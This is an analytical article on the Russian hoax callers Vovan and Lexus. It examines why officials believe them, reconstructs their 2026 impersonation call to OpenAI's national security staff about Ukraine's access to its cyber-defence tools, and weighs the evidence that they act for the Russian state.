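The recordings show only the attempts that worked. In April 2021 Volkov said that the pair had tried and failed to arrange a conference call with a European security body using his name, according to The Moscow Times' *Notorious Russian Pranksters Foiled in Latest Hoax* (2021). He also claimed that they had made "dozens or hundreds" of attempts to impersonate him. That is a loose estimate, but if it is even roughly right, many offices turned them away, and officials in general may be less gullible than the recordings suggest.

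Sympathy with the persona is the best-supported explanation for why the officials who did talk kept talking. Proofpoint's researchers told SecurityWeek that the callers chose people for what they had said about Russia or done for Ukraine, rather than for their government roles. Such people already wanted to help. Linde, one of the targets, similarly said the callers had exploited her openness to civil society.

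The evidence that officials trust callers who come with an introduction is nearly as good. The callers reached Boris Johnson through his own junior minister, Wallace through another department and OpenAI through a real Ukrainian official. It is hard to see how they would have got so far without these introductions, though the cases don't prove that the introductions were decisive.

Vovan and Lexus use urgency, as the IAEA subject lines show, but it is harder to establish whether urgency makes people careless. Albin Kurti's office in Kosovo blamed the rush of post-election calls, though this was also a convenient excuse.

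Technical problems and language barriers help the callers by providing innocent explanations for things that ought to look wrong. IST's catalogue has a separate category for impostors who said their camera wasn't working. In the call to Varadkar, the supposed African Union official said "Rossija", the Russian word for Russia, and the conversation went on. Varadkar may not have noticed, or may have put it down to a foreigner's English. People who deal with foreign officials every day get used to strange accents and bad connections, so experience may make them more tolerant of such slips.

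Proofpoint thinks the callers rely mainly on surprise and on the target not knowing the persona well. IST's report adds that leaders probably overestimate how well they know one another, so they might miss a slightly different voice or manner. This is plausible for a newly elected prime minister or an opposition leader's aide, but less so for Matulionis or for Angela Merkel, who had negotiated with the real Poroshenko for years.

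The caller's claimed rank may help, though this is mostly an inference. An aide may hesitate to ask a prime minister's office for proof of identity, and a minister may find it even harder to accuse a supposed counterpart of being an impostor. A mistaken accusation would be an immediate insult and might require an apology, while a few more minutes of polite conversation with a hoaxer can seem harmless, especially to someone who does not know that the caller is recording.

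## What happened in the OpenAI call?

In the autumn of 2026, three people who handle national security for OpenAI spent 17 minutes on a video call with someone they took for Rustem Umerov, Ukraine's foreign intelligence chief. They were Sasha Baker, who runs the company's national security policy, Caroline Zier, who leads its strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton, who handles European security. According to Biddle, who covered the hoax for The Intercept, Baker and Zier had held senior posts at the US Department of Defense, and Crampton had worked in the European Union and the United Nations. With that experience, all three probably knew how such meetings normally go.

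The conversation circulates as a recording on Rumble, which English-speaking journalists could quote directly, and as extracts in Russian, which the callers' team published and Russian news sites printed. Translating the Russian extracts back into English preserves the subject but not the speaker's exact words, and at least one English-language article seems to contain quotations produced this way.

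It is less clear what the three saw on their screens. Biddle calls the call a video conversation, but the Russian news reports do not mention what the false Umerov looked like or whether his camera was on. Nobody seems to have produced evidence of a deepfake. In an interview with RIA Novosti, the callers credited "one of the oldest human technologies", the skill of passing convincingly for another person. Prime, a Russian business news agency, relayed the interview on 18 November. The callers were joking at an AI company's expense, though, so the remark doesn't rule out software.

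### The date of the call

The exact date of the call is uncertain. On 11 November, OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the company had started investigating it "weeks ago", so it took place no later than October or the very start of November.

The other clue to the call's date comes from Crampton, who, according to Life.ru, told the callers that Ukrainian specialists had already used Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's cyber defence tools. OpenAI had announced only on 23 September that it would offer Ukraine access to its Daybreak programme. Some Ukrainian teams may have tried the tool earlier, but a call in late September or October fits better. If so, the callers held the recording for at most seven weeks, compared with more than five months for their video of Ann Linde.

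Life.ru also calls the persona the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, the job Umerov held in May, while Biddle and Vesti.ru call him the head of foreign intelligence. Life.ru probably used Umerov's old title.

### The official in San Francisco

*OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an interview in which Kuznetsov told The Intercept that the meeting with OpenAI was remarkably simple to arrange. The callers say they deceived a senior Ukrainian official who worked in San Francisco, and the official offered to set up the call.

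Vovan and Lexus gave RIA Novosti a longer account a week after releasing the recording. They said they had approached the official posing as Umerov and learned that he had been trying for some time to build contacts with OpenAI through the Ukrainian diaspora in California. He was already in touch with Baker, who had kept close ties with Ukraine since her time at the Pentagon. According to Vesti.ru, the official then arranged the call so that "Umerov" could persuade the company to give Ukraine its most advanced models and AI intended for military use.

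If this is accurate, the official had his own reason to want the call, because he was trying to win something from OpenAI and a man he took for one of Ukraine's most powerful security officials had offered to help. That would explain why he passed on the request without finding out who had made it. Baker would then have received the invitation from someone she already knew.

All of this comes from the callers. The Intercept and RIA Novosti both got the story from them, so the two reports do not corroborate each other. Evans did not explain in his statement how the request had reached OpenAI, and the Ukrainian embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Biddle's request for comment.

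OpenAI said publicly in September that Baker and Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco had announced Ukraine's access to Daybreak together. This makes the story more plausible, because it shows that Ukrainian officials in that city had dealings with her. It does not identify the official the callers say they deceived, and they have apparently not named anyone.

Vovan and Lexus describe a man still "trying" to build contacts, which would fit the weeks before the September announcement better than the weeks after. They also say the arrangements took several weeks, so they may have approached him before the deal became public and spoken to OpenAI after it. They may also have exaggerated his eagerness, since a pushy official in California would fit their claim to RIA Novosti that Ukraine was trying by every possible means to get the best American AI.

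### What OpenAI had already announced

Ukraine's use of OpenAI's cyber-defence tools, which the callers presented as one of their discoveries, was already public. On 23 September, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, OpenAI said it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukrainian teams would get tools to find software weaknesses and to write and test repairs faster. The company said Ukraine's national cyber response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems, the energy sector and telecommunications.

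Stan's *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (2026) reported the deal for the technology site The Next Web that day. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, adds that the Ukrainian government would pay nothing and get access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an advanced OpenAI model. It also cites Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who said big technology companies had long supported Ukraine, partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they got in return. Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google.

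Russian readers could have known about the deal too. RIA Novosti reported it the day it was announced. Seven weeks later, Vesti.ru quoted the callers as saying that Ukraine had "already received access" to the technology, and linked the phrase to its own September article on the subject.

### Daybreak Red

According to Life.ru, Crampton told the callers that Ukrainian specialists had used Daybreak Blue to look for vulnerabilities, check repairs and deal with the effects of cyberattacks. He said the next step could be Daybreak Red, a more advanced version for testing one's own systems more aggressively. He mentioned red teams and penetration tests, in which security staff attack their own organisation's network to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

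This was probably the most useful information in the call for a Russian intelligence officer, because software that can break into your own network can help you break into someone else's. InternetUA made the same point in September, writing that the most powerful models' ability to find vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. But Crampton was describing a possible next step in testing defences. Life.ru's headline about a move "from defence to hacking tests" makes this sound more sinister than the remarks in the article do.

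Zier talked about how to keep the wrong people from using the tools. Life.ru reports that she raised the possibility of hardware keys, small physical devices that a user needs to log in, and other physical safeguards. She said they would make it much harder for the Russians to compromise the model. The remark is embarrassing because both callers were Russian, but it would not have helped an attacker much, since hardware keys are a common precaution and work even when the attacker knows about them.

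The three also said they were willing to bring other Ukrainian state bodies into the programme, such as those responsible for computer networks and critical infrastructure. In a second Life.ru article, Baker calls the cyber-defence work a kind of pilot project for a deeper partnership. She suggested improving how OpenAI's models handle Ukrainian and working together on medical technology. Zier invited the Ukrainians to share their experience with the tools, perhaps at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and military officials. A company would say most of this to any government it hoped to keep as a partner.

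### Contacts with the two defence ministries

In September, OpenAI had named the Ministry of Digital Transformation as its partner and described the work as civilian. In the call, Crampton said the company was also in contact with Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, mainly through a colleague in Washington. This colleague had previously worked with the ministry's Delta team, whose system shows Ukrainian commanders what is happening on the battlefield. According to Life.ru, Baker called the relationship fairly new and offered to discuss the ministry's needs in more detail.

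The contact appears to have been newsworthy however it came out, though it falls well short of a military contract. A company can talk to a defence ministry about protecting the ministry's email, and the published extracts do not show what the two sides had discussed. But OpenAI had told the public about civilian infrastructure, and its staff were telling a supposed intelligence chief that they would like to hear what the military needed.

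Wilkins also writes that the three mentioned talks with the US Department of Defense about supplying Ukraine with AI tools. He does not quote them on this, and the reports in Vesti.ru and Life.ru mention contacts only with the Ukrainian ministry. The claim may be right, since OpenAI already worked for the Pentagon, but it is one of the less well-supported details of the call.

### Offensive uses and reluctance inside OpenAI

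The callers asked about selling AI services to Ukraine for offensive military use. Biddle quotes Crampton's reply in English. Crampton said OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can with Ukraine", but that it might not be possible "to get to where we want to be straight away". He then spoke of "a general reluctance on the part of many people".

It is hard to tell how much he was admitting. He may have meant that he and his colleagues wanted OpenAI to support offensive operations but had not yet won the argument. Or he may have used "not straight away" as a polite way to refuse an important contact. The first reading is reasonable because he was answering a question about offensive services, and Biddle's article takes roughly that view. But he promised nothing in the quoted words, and he gave a reason why Ukraine should not expect such support soon.

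Wilkins quotes a stronger passage in which Crampton says that many of the company's leaders would not want their technology used in offensive operations, and that "our task is to explain" that the line between offence and defence can be "quite conditional". Wilkins concludes that OpenAI's national security staff see it as their job to smooth over executives' doubts about military AI.

Wilkins probably took that passage from a translation of the Russian extracts, although he presents it as what Crampton "is heard saying". "Conditional" is an odd way to describe a line in English. Vesti.ru's Russian version uses the adjective *uslovnaya*, which literally translates as "conditional" but here means something like "notional" or "blurred". The remark about many leaders also looks like another version of the "general reluctance" that Biddle quotes.

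The general sense may still be right. Vesti.ru also reports that Crampton spoke of leaders who opposed offensive use and of a blurred boundary, which is a fair description of tools like Daybreak Red. If Crampton did say the phrase about "our task", he told a stranger that his team was lobbying its own bosses, which would be the most newsworthy remark in the call. The phrase is missing from Vesti.ru's summary, so it needs to be checked against the English recording before anyone relies on it.

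OpenAI's military work was already known to be controversial. Wilkins mentions its large contract to deploy AI in the Pentagon's classified systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called the Pentagon deal a "difficult but correct decision" at a company meeting and said it brought "very negative PR for us in the short term". UNN's *OpenAI considers NATO contract for AI deployment* cites the Wall Street Journal for this remark and, in its headline, Reuters for the possible NATO contract. The call gave a glimpse of how staff talked about the same problem to a country at war.

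The callers told RIA Novosti that they were especially pleased to have revealed "internal disputes" over military AI for Ukraine, and that they hoped the company's "aggressive ardour" would now cool. These claims are in tension, because if many people at OpenAI were reluctant to support offensive operations, the company was less eager than the callers suggested.

### Trump and Musk

The callers also asked whether the quarrel between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky could affect support for Ukraine. According to Vesti.ru, Baker called the situation regrettable, but said that much of the American government and of OpenAI's staff strongly supported Ukraine. She did not criticise Trump in the reported remarks. But OpenAI sells to his administration, so it is awkward for one of its executives to reassure a foreign official that much of the government backs Ukraine despite his quarrel with Zelensky.

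The other was Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukraine's army depends. The Ukrainians had complained about restrictions on it. According to Vesti.ru, Baker answered that Musk, to put it mildly, has no fondness for the head of OpenAI, so the company felt it was in the same boat as Ukraine. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, has attacked Altman for years in public and in court, so his hostility was already well known. Baker seems to have been making a sympathetic joke, which probably came across worse in a Russian news story than in a private meeting.

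### How the story came out

Russian outlets reported the story more than half a day before The Intercept did. The times below are from 11 November, except the one in the last row.

| Outlet | Moscow time | New York time |
|---|---|---|
| Life.ru, on Daybreak Red and hardware keys | 12:24 | 04:24 |
| Life.ru, on the wider partnership | 12:28 | 04:28 |
| Vesti.ru | 14:02 | 06:02 |
| The Intercept | 02:53 on 12 November | 18:53 on 11 November |

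Life.ru, which says on its pages that it receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, published two articles in four minutes, both based on the callers' material. It illustrated each with a picture its editors had made with ChatGPT. The state news site Vesti.ru followed about an hour and a half later and said the recording was on the pair's Telegram channel. The speed suggests that the callers' team had prepared the Russian extracts so that editors could use them without listening to 17 minutes of English, but it doesn't prove that either outlet saw the material in advance.

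The Intercept published almost 13 hours after Vesti.ru. By then, Biddle had obtained a statement from OpenAI and asked the Ukrainian embassy for one. Nothing in the Russian articles suggests that anyone sought comment from either, so his report is the better source for most purposes. It also helped the callers more than the Russian coverage could, because it included OpenAI's confirmation that the hoax had taken place.

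Russian outlets covered the story again on 18 November, when RT, Prime and Vesti.ru published versions of the RIA Novosti interview within 25 minutes of one another. On 11 November Vesti.ru had written that OpenAI intended to expand its cooperation with Ukraine in artificial intelligence. It now wrote that the call had revealed plans to expand *military* cooperation, although the interview contained no new remarks by anyone at OpenAI.

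Media outside Russia also exaggerated the call. Biddle described it as a candid conversation "about arming Ukraine", a strong phrase for a discussion of software that OpenAI had not agreed to supply. The Ukrainian news site kv.com.ua then wrote that the parties had discussed deliveries of weapons for offensive operations, though OpenAI does not make weapons. Its account reads like a summary of The Intercept's, in which the question was about AI services.

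### OpenAI's response

Evans said that OpenAI had worked internally and with "the relevant authorities" to establish that the call was a prank, and had taken steps to prevent similar situations. He did not name the authorities or describe the steps in the statement that Biddle quotes.

The statement shows that the company had become suspicious before the recording appeared. OpenAI has not explained what prompted its investigation, though perhaps it was an odd moment in the conversation or a later exchange with the real Ukrainian government. It also seems to have kept quiet until a journalist asked. That is understandable after such an embarrassment, but a warning that someone was posing as Umerov again could have helped other organisations that deal with Ukraine.

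On 18 November the callers told RIA Novosti that OpenAI had confirmed the prank and was now investigating it. They added that the investigation should start with OpenAI's own managers, who were responsible for national security and still fell for such tricks. According to Evans, the company had already reached its conclusion.

No reaction from the US government is on record, and Kyiv does not seem to have commented on the call itself. Vesti.ru mentioned in the same article that Ukraine's military intelligence had listed the pair in a database, but did not connect the listing with OpenAI.

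### A security lapse or an embarrassment?

Wilkins sees the call as an alarming failure. He asks what would stop someone with worse intentions from getting a meeting with senior staff if two pranksters can do it as a joke. He also notes that OpenAI handles classified work for the Pentagon. His headline goes further, referring to "military secrets".

The word "secrets" is hard to justify. The published extracts contain plans OpenAI was considering, a contact at a ministry and some office politics, but no technical description of a model and nothing about Ukrainian operations. Nobody has reported that the three sent the callers any documents or login details. Much of the conversation repeated what OpenAI had announced in September, and some of the rest was courtesy. Apart from the Daybreak Red plan and the defence ministry contact, the content of the call was mainly an embarrassment.

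Wilkins's point about access is stronger. These three people were talking to an impostor about who in Ukraine should get powerful hacking tools, and they told him they were open to adding more state bodies to the programme. Vovan and Lexus wanted a recording, and they published it. A spy with the same introduction could have kept the call secret and proposed a "Ukrainian agency" for enrolment a few weeks later.

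That might not have worked. OpenAI presumably checks an organisation before giving it access, and the hardware keys that Zier described would have had to go to a real person at a real address. But a request apparently backed by Umerov, and by three colleagues who believed they had met him, would have had a large advantage over one from a stranger.

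## Do they work for the Russian state?

Kuznetsov and Stolyarov have presented shows on Russian state television, and in 2024 they received a state honour in the Kremlin. But nobody has published evidence that Russian officials tell them whom to call. "Working for the Kremlin" can mean at least four things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Claim | What it means | Best public evidence | How well supported |
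|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | They want what the Russian government wants | Their own interviews | They admit it |
| Reward | State bodies or state-controlled companies pay or honour them | Television shows since 2016, a medal in 2024 | Well established |
| Help | Officials give them phone numbers, contacts or protection | A remark by Kuznetsov about friends in a state agency | Some help is likely, but its extent is unknown |
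| Direction | Officials choose their targets or questions | A British government statement in 2022 | Possible but unproved |

Being paid and honoured by a state makes it somewhat more likely that someone takes its orders, because it gives them a reason to listen to its requests. It doesn't prove that they do, since someone can accept a government's medal without ever having taken its orders.

### Shared aims

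The two men have been open about their loyalties. Stolyarov told the BBC's Russian service in March 2016 that they aimed to do "what is necessary for Russia", according to Global Voices' *Russian pranksters target Bernie Sanders* (2020). When The Moscow Times asked that month whether they were happy to be a weapon in the Kremlin's hands, Kuznetsov answered, "Why not, if it's in line with what we feel."

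Stolyarov told Meduza that he had a portrait of Putin in his kitchen, next to one of Vladislav Surkov, a former senior Kremlin official, and looked up at them for inspiration. He had once sympathised with the opposition, but changed his mind in 2010 after watching secretly filmed videos of opposition figures with drugs and a young woman sent to entrap them.

The pair also refuse to call some people for political reasons. Stolyarov said that mocking Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, would be like mocking Putin and would "immediately destabilize the country". Kuznetsov added that Kadyrov was a matter for the president. They would not call Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, because it would harm relations between Russia and Syria, a concern private comedians don't usually have.

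They also ruled out hoaxing Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. Stolyarov said they had a rule against insulting believers, although Kuznetsov seemed tempted to ask him about a church with a car wash. They later hoaxed Epiphanius, the head of Ukraine's independent Orthodox church, so they apparently don't apply the rule to foreign clergy.

Vovan and Lexus have given different reasons for never calling Putin. In 2016 they told The Moscow Times that he was off limits because they respected him. In January 2019 they told the Ukrainian news site Strana.ua that they could not get through, since Putin had no telephone and used encrypted lines. The technical explanation may be true, but respect or prudence is more believable, because Stolyarov had earlier laughed at people who believed in "super-protected communications" and said that nobody had ever tried to break through.

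Stolyarov also told the BBC that some recordings, including compromising ones, would harm Russia because other political forces would exploit them. He said the pair believed in fighting corrupt officials but judged each case to avoid harming the country politically. If they hold recordings back for that reason, the published calls will favour the Kremlin even if nobody there reviews the targets.

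This weakens the most common argument that the state directs the pair, which is that they nearly always embarrass Russia's opponents. Loyal volunteers who follow the news would choose much the same people as agents with instructions. Kuznetsov made a similar point to Meduza, saying that the pair's subjects overlapped with the Kremlin's media priorities and joking that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, must therefore have "given us a mission".

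### Television, a medal and a telephone

In April 2016 the pair began presenting a weekly show called *Zvonok* ("The Call") on NTV, a national channel that EUvsDisinfo describes as Kremlin-controlled. Kuznetsov had told The Moscow Times in March that they were already "on staff" at a national channel. Later that month he told Meduza that they would be on a fixed-term contract, not on the staff. In both versions, the channel was hiring them.

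They later had a show on Rutube, which belongs to Gazprom-Media. Gazprom-Media's main owner is the state energy company Gazprom, according to *Vovan and Lexus* (2022) by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. After the invasion of Ukraine, the state-run Channel One also took them on. Novaya Gazeta Europe dates their state television programme to October 2023 and says millions of people watch them go through extracts from their calls.

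The newspaper argues that the programme refutes their description of themselves as "self-employed". The programme does make them less independent, though a television contract is ordinary work and plenty of Russian entertainers have one. A producer could also influence whom they call. An editor at Channel One who wants a Russian writer for next month's programme could direct them effectively without involving a spy. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be a natural way for such a show to work.

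On 3 July 2024, the month after they released their video of David Cameron, the pair attended an award ceremony at the Kremlin. The state news agency RIA published a picture of them holding champagne and wearing what looked like the Order of Friendship, according to NDTV's *Russian Pranksters Who Target Western Politicians Get State Award* (2024). The honour was officially for their service to peace, friendship and understanding between peoples.

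The medal was apparently for their work in general rather than the Cameron call in particular. UNITED24 Media's *Infamous Russian Pranksters Vovan and Lexus Receive State Awards at Kremlin* quotes a statement that calls it a "cumulative award based on their overall activities" and says that it legitimises prank journalism "at the highest level". UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian government project, but here it was relaying Russian reports. The medal proves that the state approves of their work, but not that it commissioned any of it, since governments also decorate singers and athletes.

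The pair said officials had been thanking them for years. Stolyarov told Meduza that Sergei Aksyonov, the head of annexed Crimea, had thanked them for calls about the sabotage of the peninsula's power lines, called himself a fan and offered them a plane to Moscow. Natalia Poklonskaya, a prosecutor whom Kuznetsov had once offered a photo shoot in *Maxim*, was also said to have thanked them. According to The Express Tribune, they also claimed that Russia's Investigative Committee had praised them. These stories come from the pair, who had an interest in sounding important.

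There is better evidence for a gesture by Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that at an award ceremony in about 2022 she gave them a clunky government telephone and told them to call and "delight us and the wider world with new revelations". She was publicly encouraging more calls, and her ministry later used some of the results. But she named no target, and officials secretly giving orders would have had little need to joke about it on stage.

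EUvsDisinfo says the pair's Telegram channel raises money for supplies to Russian troops at the front. That money goes from their followers to the army, so it isn't evidence that the state pays them. But the fundraising contradicts their claim, which Global Voices reported in 2020, that they have no political agenda.

### Phone numbers and protection

Many people suspect the security services are involved, simply because the pair reach presidents and ministers. Mark Feygin, the lawyer who passed the forged Poroshenko letter to Nadiya Savchenko in March 2016, told The Moscow Times that it was "clear where they got the phone numbers and who's behind them". Savchenko said that whole departments of the Russian special services had taken part.

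Their case is weak support for that argument. Feygin was defending a famous client and talking to journalists, so his number could have been found without help from spies. Stolyarov told Meduza that he asked on Facebook for Ukrainian speakers, got 11 replies within half an hour, and had the letter translated by the volunteers in about an hour. This is only his account, but the steps he describes are not difficult.

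"Lots of people like us, and they leak phone numbers to us," Stolyarov said, but he refused to identify anyone. He insisted that the FSB was not among them because it was too bureaucratic and would have to "jump through a million hoops to get a single phone number". Kuznetsov likewise told The Moscow Times that the FSB would have taken months to approve the Savchenko plan.

This is a weak defence. An officer who likes their work could send them a number without asking anyone's permission. In the same Meduza interview, Kuznetsov came close to admitting to such help. He said the pair had got the number of a drug addict known as Artemych, whom they called for fun, "from some friends at the Federal Drug Control Service", then a state agency. He had just joked that the FSB wanted Artemych dead, so he may have been joking about the number too. If he was serious, a state employee had given them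 a private citizen's number so that they could torment him.

A favour like that is much smaller than supplying a foreign president's private number. The pair hardly seem to have needed the state's help for the well-documented calls. They told The Moscow Times that they got the Moldovan president's mobile number from his spokesman. Anyone could have set up the email accounts that Proofpoint traced to them. The emails are what two experienced hoaxers and a few assistants would produce, though an intelligence service might have wanted the pair to look like amateurs.

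They had some access to Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Stolyarov said he had visited the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic at its invitation, to gather material for a play, and that its fighters escorted his party to the airport. He arranged the trip through Pavel Gubarev, a separatist leader whom he said he saw often. The trip suggests friendly contacts with people fighting on Russia's side, and such people may be among those who give the pair phone numbers.

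The state could also help the pair by protecting them from prosecution. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that some people suspected ties to the security services partly because of "the protection they appear to enjoy". By then the pair had impersonated Putin, his spokesman and Russia's ambassador to Ukraine, and Feygin had promised to file a formal complaint about the forged letter.

But Russia was not prosecuting other prank callers at that time either. The authorities may have protected the pair, or they may have lacked a suitable law and had no interest in finding one. Either way, the pair have worked for years without having to fear the police, which is an advantage in Russia.

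### Britain's accusation

The British government has made the most serious official accusation. On 21 March 2022, four days after Ben Wallace spoke to a caller posing as Ukraine's prime minister, Boris Johnson's spokesman said that the Russian state "was responsible" for the hoax calls to ministers, according to ITV News' *Putin's Russia to blame for hoax calls targeting senior ministers* (2022). PoliticsHome's *Downing Street Says Russian State Was Behind Hoax Calls* reported that, besides Wallace and Priti Patel, the callers had tried to reach Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, but her office did not put the call through.

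The spokesman said that such calls were standard practice for Russian information operations and that disinformation was "straight from the Kremlin playbook", but he gave no evidence. His argument rests on resemblance and may be circular, because Vovan and Lexus had made many of the best-known calls of this kind. Counting those calls as Russian state operations already assumes that the pair work for the state.

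At that point the public did not know who had called Wallace. City A.M.'s *Embarrassing* reports that the first clip came out only after the accusation, with a promise of the "full interview" within a few days. *Kremlin behind hoax video calls made to cabinet ministers, No 10 reveals* (Merrick, 2022) mentions fears that the Russians would doctor the footage. The government therefore had a reason to blame Moscow quickly, because viewers would be less likely to trust a clip they already thought of as Russian propaganda.

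ITV News wrote that the impostors were trying to obtain classified security information. That would not by itself show that they were spying, because the pair ask about weapons in most of their calls, and a minister's indiscreet answer is useful to propagandists as well as spies. Wallace ordered an inquiry into the call, but before it could have finished, he said he believed Russia was to blame.

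Britain may well have had secret intelligence about the callers, and its agencies were better placed than any journalist to find out who was behind them. But it does not seem to have published any of that intelligence since. Without it, outsiders can give the statement some weight as the judgment of a well-informed government, but they also have reason to be cautious, because the same government was explaining how two of its ministers had been fooled.

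In their 2016 BBC interview, the callers said that Russian opposition figures and Ukrainian officials blamed the special services to avoid blame themselves, according to EUvsDisinfo. After the Meloni call in 2023, Kuznetsov said in remarks published by the Italian site Tutto Notizie that it suited the media to describe a costly intelligence operation instead of two simple people. The callers are right that embarrassed officials have a motive to blame the special services, and several of their targets blamed deepfakes for the same reason, on little evidence. But an official with that motive can still be right about who was behind a call.

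Proofpoint calls the pair "Russia-aligned", a much weaker claim than Britain's. The label means that their activity serves Russian interests, but it does not specify how much the Russian government supports them. Proofpoint's researchers had studied the pair's emails from the same month as the British calls, including some in the name of the same Ukrainian prime minister, and were the only outsiders to publish technical evidence about that campaign.

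### Ukrainian lists and a European analysis

Ukraine has sanctioned the pair. Its War and Sanctions portal had entries for both men by October 2023. Vesti.ru mentioned in November 2026 that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has them in a database, which is probably the portal's section on "mouthpieces of the Kremlin".

That section had 176 entries at one recent update by HUR, as the agency is known. The update added a writer who calls for the end of Ukrainian independence and a blogger who portrays Putin as a superhero and justifies the annexation of Ukrainian territory. HUR describes what these people say and publish, not who instructs them. If it listed Vovan and Lexus on the same grounds, the listing supports the claim that they share the Russian state's aims. Ukraine is also at war with Russia and has no reason to be cautious about accusing two men who keep impersonating its leaders.

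In an April 2026 analysis, EUvsDisinfo made the fullest case for treating the pair as part of the Russian state's work. It argued that their calls are best understood as part of the Kremlin's wider operations in FIMI, the EU's term for covert or deceptive foreign influence. It cited as evidence that the pair repeat pro-Kremlin themes, that outlets linked to those operations spread their recordings, and that state channels and the Kremlin have rewarded them.

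All of that is true, and together it makes "harmless comedians" a misleading description. But near the end, the analysis calls their work an instrument of "state-aligned influence", which is a more modest claim than saying the calls are part of an operation. A propaganda outlet can pick up a useful recording without having ordered it, so showing that the calls are part of an operation would require evidence of coordination before a call took place. EUvsDisinfo has no such evidence, and it should have claimed only alignment, which it supports well.

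Julia Smirnova, an analyst at ISD, was more careful on German television in 2022. She said the calls were "very much in the Kremlin's interests" and that their mix of entertainment and propaganda reached people who did not watch the state news. That gives the state a reason to support the pair, whoever thought of the calls.

### The calls to Russian writers

In December 2023 the pair called two popular Russian writers who lived abroad and opposed the war, Boris Akunin in London and Dmitry Bykov in the United States. Akunin believed he was talking to Volodymyr Zelensky and his culture minister. He said he supported Ukraine and had organised a fundraiser, which Novaya Gazeta Europe says was for Ukrainian troops. Bykov said he wanted to "be useful to Ukraine".

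The reaction in Russia was fast and harsh. Andrei Gurulyov, a member of parliament, called Akunin an enemy who "must be destroyed". Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the writers' words mattered, not how someone had organised the conversation. By 15 December the publisher AST had stopped publishing both men, and large bookshops had stopped selling their books. The online bookseller Litres explained that their statements required "legal assessment". Within days the authorities added Akunin to the register of "terrorists and extremists", and investigators searched Zakharov, a publisher that was still selling his books.

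In February 2024 the pair called Lyudmila Ulitskaya, another leading novelist, who told them she gave some of her royalties to help Ukraine. AST stopped paying her, libraries in Moscow reportedly removed her books, and in March the government labelled her a foreign agent.

These calls look most like work for the state. The authorities acted within days, and the punishments fell on people they already disliked. The literary critic Galina Yuzefovich said the booksellers had probably acted under direct pressure, most likely after a call from the presidential administration. If she is right, officials directed the booksellers after the recordings came out, but they may not have directed the callers beforehand.

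Novaya Gazeta Europe concedes that there is no evidence of "direct co-operation" between Vovan and Lexus and the authorities, but says that since the invasion any doubts about their coordination with the presidential administration "have evaporated". Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Its main argument is that the pair began targeting anti-war writers and artists soon after starting their state television show. It also quotes a source close to the Kremlin who was confident that the pair would keep tricking cultural figures into talking about support for Ukraine's army, and that the authorities would use the answers as a pretext for more repression.

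The source may have known of a plan, or may have inferred one from watching the programme. The argument from timing has some force, but the change was less sudden than the newspaper suggests. In September 2017 the pair claimed responsibility for a letter in the name of Kirill Serebrennikov, a theatre director whom the Russian authorities were prosecuting. In it, The Moscow Times reported, "Serebrennikov" told a German actor that Ukraine's president had offered him a theatre and money for a propaganda film. The pair were therefore already making trouble for an artist at odds with the Russian state six years before they called Akunin.

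A show for Russian viewers also needs people they know, and Akunin is far better known in Russia than most European ministers. But the pair saw what happened to Akunin and Bykov, and two months later they hoaxed Ulitskaya too. Whether or not anyone instructed them, they knew by then that their recordings could help the state punish people.

### Calls that fit badly with state direction

Kuznetsov's first political hoaxes were on Russian officials. He fooled Vladimir Churov, the election chief, and then called the sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, in June 2012 and got him to apologise for drunken behaviour by athletes. By 2015 the targets also included the culture minister, Vladimir Medinsky, and Vitaly Milonov, a St Petersburg politician known for his campaigns against gay people. Stolyarov told Meduza that the Milonov call "exposed him completely".

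The state is unlikely to have ordered these calls. But most of the important ones were made before or soon after the annexation of Crimea, and some were made before the two men worked together. They are good evidence that Kuznetsov did not start out as a government agent, but they don't show much about what he has been doing since 2022. When the pair hoaxed Bernie Sanders in 2020, Global Voices wrote that duping a prominent Russian politician would be their boldest prank yet.

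The Elton John call is better evidence because the pair were working together by then and impersonated Putin. A government planning a publicity stunt would probably have avoided the confusion that followed, though the episode made Putin look gracious.

In 2021 one of the pair told Vice News that the Kremlin was unlikely to be interested in the Greta Thunberg stories, the singer Billie Eilish or the actor Joaquin Phoenix. That seems right, but the celebrity calls are evidence only against the idea that the state directs everything the pair do, because people who take instructions on some calls can make others for fun. The Phoenix call also took little extra work, since it used much the same script as one to Maxine Waters, an American congresswoman. And, as Smirnova's argument implies, celebrity calls bring in viewers who will later see the political ones.

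Their habit of publishing the calls is also evidence against their being spies, because each release can ruin a useful disguise. Publishing makes little sense for an intelligence service, although it makes good sense for propaganda. But they could be keeping other calls secret, and an outsider would have no way of knowing.

Elena Milchanovska, a journalist at the Russian newspaper Sobesednik, claimed in 2016 to have proved that they had never worked for the Kremlin. According to Global Voices' *The Awkward Story of How Russia's Top Pranksters Weren't Really Pranked* (2016), she said she had posed as a member of the presidential staff and hired Stolyarov to hoax Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. She said she offered him 50,000 roubles and he asked for at least 200,000 (then about $3,000). She concluded from his behaviour that he had never been inside the administration's offices.

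Kuznetsov told the website TJournal that the meeting had never happened. He gave the site a recording in which Milchanovska begged him not to reveal that she had made the story up. The recording came from a professional hoaxer, but Milchanovska offered even less evidence for her account. Her story should not count as evidence for or against the pair's independence.

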